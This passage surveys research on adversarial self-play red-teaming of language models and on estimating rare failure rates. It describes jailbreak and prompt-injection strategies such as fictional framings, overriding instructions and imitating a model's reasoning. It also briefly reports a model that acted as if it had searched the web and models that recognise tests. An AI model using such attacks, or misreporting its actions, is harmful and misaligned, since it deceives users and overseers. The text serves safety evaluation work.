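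They tested the method on five models. On a set of disguised harmful requests from the benchmark WildJailbreak, it cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks cut the rate only to 50.5%. The method left the model about as willing as before to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The improvement was smaller against X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages and adapts to the model's answers; its success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

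### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of the game. A judge gives each attack $x$ and answer $y$ a score $r(x, y)$ between −1 and 1, with harmful answers scoring below zero. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\, \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

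The theorem states that if the two policies are in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least zero. It assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful.

Let $V$ be the average score at the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategies. The defender could refuse everything and score zero, so $V$ must be at least zero. The attacker could send one particular prompt every time, so no prompt can have an average score below $V$. Every prompt therefore scores at least zero on average.

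This argument covers only the average score of a defender that answers the same prompt in different ways. If nine answers score 1 and one scores −1, the average is 0.8, but the defender still fails one time in ten.

The guarantee also does not cover usefulness. Suppose that for some harmful request, no answer scores better than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the two are in equilibrium even though the defender is useless. Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds in their training to avoid this outcome.

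The theorem requires a true equilibrium, in which no prompt would help the attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reach in practice. Oliehoek and colleagues showed that training can also settle where no small change helps either side, and the reward curves would level off there just as they would at a true equilibrium. The trained models had not reached a point where every prompt gets a safe answer, since Qwen2.5-14B still failed on more than a third of the disguised WildJailbreak requests.

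The judge's scores also have to be accurate, because the theorem guarantees only that the judge gives the answer a score of at least zero. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmful answer for a safe one, more training can't fix the problem, because the defender isn't penalized for giving that answer and the attacker isn't rewarded for exposing it.

Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their results don't depend on one judge's mistakes. They trained a model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. The tests with adaptive attacks used other judges, and the models also improved on benchmarks with predefined labels. This makes it unlikely that the models merely learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that several automatic judges share, like those the human reviewers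 in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found.

The actual training also differs from the game in the theorem. Refusing a harmful request earns a positive reward instead of zero, and the attacker's reward for preserving the seed's intent has no counterpart in the defender's reward. The two roles also share weights, so changing one role's policy affects the other's. The theorem is therefore a reason to try self-play, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained this way is safe.

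### Two models that take turns

AdvGRPO trains the attacker and defender as separate models. At first only the attacker learns, training against GPT-4.1. It then trains against a Qwen2.5-7B defender that also learns. The table shows the ASR on four benchmarks and, in the last column, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers. AdvGame also trains two separate models, but it uses comparisons between pairs of interactions instead of GRPO.

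| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

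AdvGame produced the safest defender, but it refused many more harmless requests than the AdvGRPO defenders. The comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. *Learning to Attack and Defend* took its Self-RedTeam figures from the AdvGame paper. For the same original model, Liu and colleagues now report an ASR of 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% of harmless requests answered.

The larger attacker produced a safer defender. Training the attacker alone first also seems to help. When the researchers skipped this step, the average ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between the three runs. They explain that resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so an untrained attacker soon loses nearly every time. The defender then has little to learn from, and the attacker is in the same position as the chess attacker that never won.

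DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, remained the hardest benchmark for the defender trained with the larger attacker. The paper suggests that its attacker used too few kinds of attack to prepare the defender for these jailbreaks.

### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

GPT-Red trains against many defenders at once. In each round, the system picks one of the defenders and a task, such as answering a question from a user's files. It also picks a place where a stranger's text could reach the defender, usually the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a secret key. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The system discards the trial runs and checks that the attack is valid, then inserts it and lets the defender continue from there. It scores the two sides under separate rules and uses reinforcement learning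 to update both.

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. They had first studied self-play on a smaller scale, with one attacker and one defender. The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered once the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override earlier instructions and only later imitated the defender's own reasoning. The defender ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers, even when those attackers could test drafts of their attacks.

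In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that adding defenders helped, especially ones that were robust to different types of attack. Suppose there are three defenders, each with its own weakness. An attack targeted at one defender's weakness works on that defender 80% of the time and on each of the others 10% of the time. A general-purpose attack works on each defender 50% of the time. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart should always use the general-purpose attack, because a targeted attack succeeds only 33% of the time on average. An attacker that can test its drafts on the defender can work out which one it faces and succeed 80% of the time.

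But if the general-purpose attack worked 90% of the time on all three, the attacker would still do best to repeat it, so a larger population helps only if no single attack works well on every member.

To see whether the attacker tailored its attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. This doesn't prove that it used nine different strategies, since two models might fall for the same trick worded differently. Because the defenders were frozen, the experiment tested the effect of having many defenders but not the effect of having defenders that learn.

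Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It did well against the defender it had trained against but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself. They give no figures for these results or for the runs with a single defender, so it is hard to tell how large either effect was.

### How GPT-5.6 did on held-out attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues first measured how often each attack worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all tasks in which a model writes and runs code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

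GPT-Red also attacked a series of OpenAI models in scenarios based on a public prompt-injection competition, testing drafts of its attacks on each model. Its average success rate per attempt fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed the human-written attacks from the competition, and GPT-5.6's resistance rate was 100% once a human check had corrected one grading error. Resistance to direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

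OpenAI built the attacker, designed most of the tests and ran all of them, so independent confirmation would be valuable. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its weights had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The Go results suggest that this is another reason for caution, because the retrained KataGo also resisted its original attacker, but only until that attacker trained against the new networks. The equivalent test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it.

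### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

A defender that also learns should make the attacker's most-used strategy less rewarding and so push the attacker to find others. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied as measured by embeddings (21.8% in an earlier version of the paper), and their variety stayed high throughout training. GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 with the fixed defender.

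*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. But the paper measured variety in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so these measurements can't show what difference a learning defender makes. Most of these attackers' prompts presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording raised the embedding measure of variety from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. With the bonus, the attacker found more settings for its stories but still relied on harmless-sounding fictional or professional scenarios.

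*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) provides the missing comparison, using the same models as the earlier study of attack diversity retention (ADR). An ADR of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as varied as they were before training. In one run, the defender learned after every second attacker update. In another it stayed frozen, and in a third it learned while the attacker trained at half the normal learning rate.

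| | Defender learns | Defender frozen | Defender learns, attacker at half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 96% | 77% | 50% |

The learning defender delayed the loss of variety by about six updates but didn't prevent it. A study that stopped after 12 updates would have found a large benefit, but most of it had disappeared by update 24. The slower attacker kept more variety but was much less successful.

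Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which counts only success. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output overall. Attacks that resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender had just been updated. This fits the idea that training reinforces whatever already works, but Tava didn't change the reward to test it directly.

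Each condition had only one run, and chance differences between runs can be large. The run with a learning defender and the run with a frozen defender used identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADRs differed by 0.16 after the second. Tava planned the analysis of the first 12 updates in advance and decided to continue to 24 after seeing the results, so the later figures are exploratory.

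The disagreement with Self-RedTeam may come from several differences between the experiments:

| | Self-RedTeam | Tava's run with a learning defender |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model in both roles | Separate attacker and defender |
| Starting material | 26,000 harmful and harmless seeds | 96 harmful requests, used repeatedly |
| Attacker's reward | Success, keeping the seed's intent, correct format | Success only |
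| Defender's training | Learns alongside the attacker throughout | About 12 small steps after every two attacker updates |
| Attacker's success against the current defender | Falls as the defender improves | Rises to about 60% |

The last two rows may matter most. Near the end of training, Tava's defender still failed against 57% to 65% of the training attacks, and more than 80% of those attacks began with the same four words. Because that formula still worked, training put little pressure on the attacker to change it. Self-RedTeam's defender learned to resist its attacker, so old attacks stopped working. Tava acknowledges that training the defender more extensively could give a different result.

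The two studies also measure variety differently. Tava compares attacks on the same request, which mostly removes the effect of the topic. In Self-RedTeam's comparison, the attacker with the fixed defender kept writing about disinformation campaigns regardless of the seed's topic, and only about 60% of its attacks preserved the seed's intent. Part of the 17.8% may therefore reflect a wider range of topics. The tactic counts are better evidence that self-play also produced more ways of attacking.

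## From the attacker's success rate to the rate of failure in use

GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. A developer can't conclude from this that GPT-5.6 fails in 4% of conversations, because GPT-Red doesn't choose its prompts the way users do. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the victim fails on prompt $x$, there are three different questions to ask about it:

| Question | Quantity |
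|---|---|
| Can the victim fail? | Whether $f(x) > 0$ for some $x$ |
| How often does the attacker make it fail? | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[f(x)]$, the ASR per attempt |
| How often does it fail in use? | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$ |

One confirmed failure shows that the model can fail. Training the attacker raises the failure rate on prompts drawn from the attacker's policy, $\pi$. It does not change the failure rate on prompts drawn from the deployment distribution, $D$, which consists of the prompts the model receives in use, weighted by how often they occur.

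The numbers can lie very far apart, as in this invented example:

| Kind of prompt | Share of the attacker's prompts | Share of real prompts | Victim fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of attacks | 90% | 1 in a million | 40% |
| Everything else | 10% | Nearly all | 1 in 10 million |

$$\text{ASR} = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 10^{-7} \approx 0.36$$

$$\text{rate in use} \approx 10^{-6} \times 0.4 + 10^{-7} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

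The attacker succeeds 36% of the time, while the victim fails on 5 in 10 million real prompts. At that rate, there would still be 500 failures in a billion prompts, 400 from the family and 100 from everything else.

The ratio between the attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of failure in use is also not fixed. Suppose the next version of the victim fails on only 4% of the prompts in the family but on one in a million other prompts. The ASR falls tenfold, to 3.6%, while the number of failures per billion real prompts doubles to about 1,040, so a developer who compared the two versions by ASR would pick the one that fails more often in use.

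The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries, as in the example above. In its tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

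### Reweighting the attacker's results

In principle, a tester can calculate the rate in use from the attacker's own prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{\pi(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\frac{D(x)}{\pi(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

This method, called importance weighting, weights each failure by how often its prompt occurs in use divided by how often the attacker produces it. In the example, prompts from the family get a weight of about 1.1 in a million and all others about 10, which gives the correct failure rate of 5 in 10 million.

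The identity holds only if the attacker has a nonzero probability of writing each user prompt that the victim fails on. An attacker that has settled on a few attacks doesn't meet this condition in practice, because it almost never writes the other prompts, even if a KL penalty keeps their probabilities above zero.

Sampling causes trouble even when the condition holds. If the attacker in the example writes 10,000 prompts, about 9,000 belong to the family and 3,600 of those succeed, which contributes 4 in 10 million to the estimate. The chance that any of the other 1,000 prompts succeeds is only about 1 in 10,000, so the tester will almost certainly miss the remaining fifth of the risk. If one did succeed, its weight of 10 would make the estimate about 2,000 times too high. The method is right on average, but nearly every estimate is too low. To see one success outside the family, the tester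 would need about 100 million of the attacker's prompts, or 10 million real ones.

The weights are also hard to calculate. A developer has logs of real prompts but no probability for each possible prompt, and the attacker's exact wording probably never appeared in the logs. Weighting by family avoids this problem but assumes that users' prompts in a family cause the failure as often as the attacker's do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give reason to doubt this assumption. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. A trained attacker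 looks for the most effective wording, so weighting by family is likely to overstate how often users cause the failure.

The best attacker for estimating the failure rate in use would write each failing prompt in proportion to how many failures it causes there. In the example, 80% of its successes would come from the family and 20% from other prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* trains attackers towards a distribution of this kind, the posterior over prompts given that a behaviour occurred. But the posterior depends on an assumption about which prompts are common, and it reflects real use only if that assumption does.

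### Searching for probable failures

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars build likelihood into the attacker's reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely path to a failure. The attacker controls the simulated environment, for example a pedestrian who crosses in front of a car. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the problem as maximising the probability of a whole sequence of events, subject to the sequence ending in a failure:

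$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T}\ \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

$E$ is the set of failure states, such as collisions. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the attacker can receive $\log P(a_t \mid s_t)$ as a reward at each step. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the attacker usually gets 0 at the end if it reached a failure state, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance by which it missed.

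Suppose the pedestrian can cause a collision through three slightly unusual movements, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or through one leap with a probability of 1 in a million. The natural log-probability term in the attacker's reward is about −6.9 for the first path and −13.8 for the second. If the attacker were rewarded only for collisions, both paths would earn the same reward.

The likelihood reward can also teach the attacker to take only likely actions and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The distance penalty helps prevent this, but for some systems nobody knows how to define a useful distance. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards are hard to find. It found failures without a distance measure in pedestrian scenarios that other reinforcement-learning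 methods couldn't solve.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the ACAS X team, and the results contributed to the system's certification.

The probability of the most probable failure is only part of the total failure rate. If a simulation has one failure with a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of 1 in a billion each, the total rate is eleven times the probability of the first. Adaptive stress testing would return the first failure, whose probability is a lower bound on the total rate.

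*ASTPrompter* (2024) brings the idea to language models by looking for unsafe prompts with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Low perplexity rules out nonsense strings, but it doesn't measure how often a prompt occurs in use. A 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of only $10^{-20}$, because perplexity averages over tokens while the prompt's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The model that supplies $p$ may also poorly approximate what people ask a chatbot. An aircraft simulator includes an explicit model of how likely each event is, but a language model comes with no equivalent.

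### Learning where the failures are

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used an adversarial search to estimate a failure rate directly. They tested a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The attacker could choose only starting conditions that the simulator normally produces, so it stayed within the deployment distribution.

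The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting poses at random would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's training took.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network $\hat f(x)$ to predict the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide useful training data, so the network learned from failures recorded earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To find a failure, the attacker drew many starting conditions and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability. This took a median of 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing.

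To estimate the rate, they drew ordinary starting conditions and tested each one with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$. With $C_t = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat p = Z \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{C_t}{\sqrt{\hat f(x_t)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ over ordinary starting conditions. A condition with a predicted failure probability of 1% is tested a tenth as often as one that is certain to fail, and a failure from it counts ten times as much. The square root gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are correct. Wrong predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as none of them is zero.

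This method needed 750 episodes for the car to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those in the search for a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure rather than stop at one.

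The method also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester couldn't rank those 36. Choosing with the learned predictor instead led to a version over three times as reliable.

This approach depends on the earlier agents failing in ways related to the final one. If the final agent has a new weakness, $\hat f$ may be close to zero where it fails, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a poor predictor when failures are common enough for random tests to find, but doesn't help much with the rarest ones.

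### Very small probabilities in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can estimate a failure rate if the tester can calculate the importance weights. To make this possible, they drew each token of a prompt independently from a known distribution, such as common tokens in Python code. They counted it as a failure when a small transformer with one to four layers predicted a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

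One of their methods searches for prompts using the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution, $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token and $T$ sets how hard the search pushes. The ideal attacker under a KL penalty has the same form. Its weights are therefore available too, but only relative to the initial language model, which isn't a model of real users.

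Another method, which doesn't search, records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits the activations from each prompt into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. Wu and Hilton note that such a method could work even where a search is hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. In their tests, though, the search methods did better.

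*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and prompts and raised a problem with that comparison. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice.

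Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion could be split into nine stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, which is common enough to sample. The method searches over activations instead of text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer may well prefer an overestimate for a catastrophic failure. Both methods still rely on assumptions about how activations are distributed, and neither gives the developer a prompt to examine.

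These experiments cover single tokens in tiny models. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer of any length, but for one prompt at a time. They make an unsafe version $q$ of the victim by shifting its internal activations, sample answers $y$ from it, and weight each harmful answer by $p(y \mid x) / q(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the original victim. Because both are language models, the tester can calculate this ratio exactly. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling repeatedly from $p$, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the victim's parameters, and it estimates $f(x)$ for a prompt but not how often users send that prompt.

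Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses a propensity bound to train attackers on behaviours too rare to give them a useful reward. According to the lab's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, this bound is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce explains that a separate proposal model supplies the samples, which gives the attacker a smoother reward.

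Jensen's inequality shows how such a bound can work. Let $S$ be the set of answers that show the behaviour, and let the proposal model $q$ write only answers in $S$. Then

$$\log P(S \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\right]$$

Suppose one prompt leads to the behaviour once in 100,000 answers and another once in 10,000. A few hundred samples from the victim would probably not include the behaviour for either prompt. With a good proposal model, the right-hand side would be close to −11.5 for the first prompt and −9.2 for the second, so the attacker learns that the second is better. If the proposal model covers only some of the answers in $S$, the bound is looser. As with the lower bound on exploitability, a low value may only mean that the search was weak. Even a high value does not measure how often anyone writes that prompt.

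### Repeated attempts

For an attack that succeeds 3.8% of the time, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives the chance of at least one success in 100 as

$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{100} \approx 98\%$$

The true figure is lower if some requests are much easier to attack than others, as in the earlier example of two victims with the same average ASR. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

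$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha + \beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance of success. With the average fixed at 3.8%, the results after 100 attempts differ widely:

| How success probabilities vary between requests | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
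| Not at all | 98% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 80% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 67% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 32% |

Angell and colleagues measured this growth on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. If each answer to every request had a 1.6% chance of being harmful, that figure would have been almost 100%. Across the five models, the share after 10,000 answers ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. As with Best-of-N, some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as harmful.

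The Beta model still assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, which is reasonable when an attacker repeatedly sends an identical prompt to an unchanged model. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed eventually than this assumption implies, and one who keeps rewording a trick that the victim has learned to resist is less likely to.

### Forecasting from a small test

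Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences between prompts to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the $f(x)$ defined above, even if the prompt hasn't caused a failure. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large $n$

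$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that the tester estimates from the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the best in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The factor is two thirds, so the forecast for the best in 10,000 is about 0.2%, and for the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

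Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested several Claude models, mostly by calculating the probability that a prompt would produce one fixed harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to transformed probabilities from all the test prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

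They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f(x_i)\right)$$

This can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't test them on prompts from a different distribution. Their prompts came from a red-team model, so the results show how well a tester can predict what more prompts from that model would find. They used these predictions to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from one attacker or fewer from another that used more of the budget per prompt. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the choice that was right most often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the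 forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed harmful answer with their own estimates of $f(x)$. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets, which makes the test easier than one on entirely new requests.

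### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real traffic can sample from the deployment distribution directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how well the earlier results predicted its behaviour in use.

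For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which resemble a successful attacker's output, was right 54% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. This comparison covers only disallowed content such as sexual material, because the prompts didn't cover the other categories.

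The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 weren't significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

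Replayed conversations also avoid a problem that importance weighting can't correct. The identity assumes that $f(x)$ is the same in a test as in use, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

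Researchers outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead of the company's traffic. Predictions based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic.

Replaying logged conversations can still miss the rarest failures. In the invented example, a replay of one million conversations would have about a 61% chance of containing no failures, although the victim would fail 500 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the bias. This is also importance weighting, but the developer can calculate the weights because every prompt comes from the logs. The method can't find failures on prompts that nobody has sent yet, including those from attackers who change their methods when a new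 model comes out.

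## Whether trained attackers resemble real ones

A trained attacker can produce attacks that aren't in any log, but a developer also needs to know what they can infer from its success about the people who will attack the released model. Security researchers and measurement researchers answer this question differently.

### The case for testing the worst case

In computer security, testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the same standard to language models. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human testers, adapting their methods to each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of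 most defences had found attack success rates near zero. Those tests had used fixed collections of known attacks, or generic search methods with little computing power.

Real attackers study a defence and adapt to it, so Nasr and colleagues expect real attacks to differ from those in any fixed test set. An attacker who needs only one success can ignore failed attempts, so a low average success rate offers little protection. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of the effort required, so they don't count a defence as secure if a few days of GPU time can break it. In Go, Tseng and colleagues instead measured a program's robustness by how much effort a successful attack took.

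By this standard, GPT-5.6's perfect record against replayed human attacks is weak evidence of robustness. People wrote those attacks for other models, and a replayed attack can't adapt.

### The measurement objection

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate (ASR) to the survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing the two-year survival rate on a new treatment with the three-year rate on an old one doesn't show which treatment is better. What an ASR measures likewise depends on which harmful goals the tester chose, what counts as success, and what the attacker was allowed to do. Two ASRs are comparable only if these match and the judge measures success accurately for both.

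One published comparison of two jailbreaking methods reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the second sampled only one. The gap therefore reflects the number of tries as well as the quality of the attacks.

An attacker can seem skilled just by repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, and the best one reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an elaborate attack may add little to repeating the request.

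The goals can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in that collection and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high attack success rate on the other nine is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

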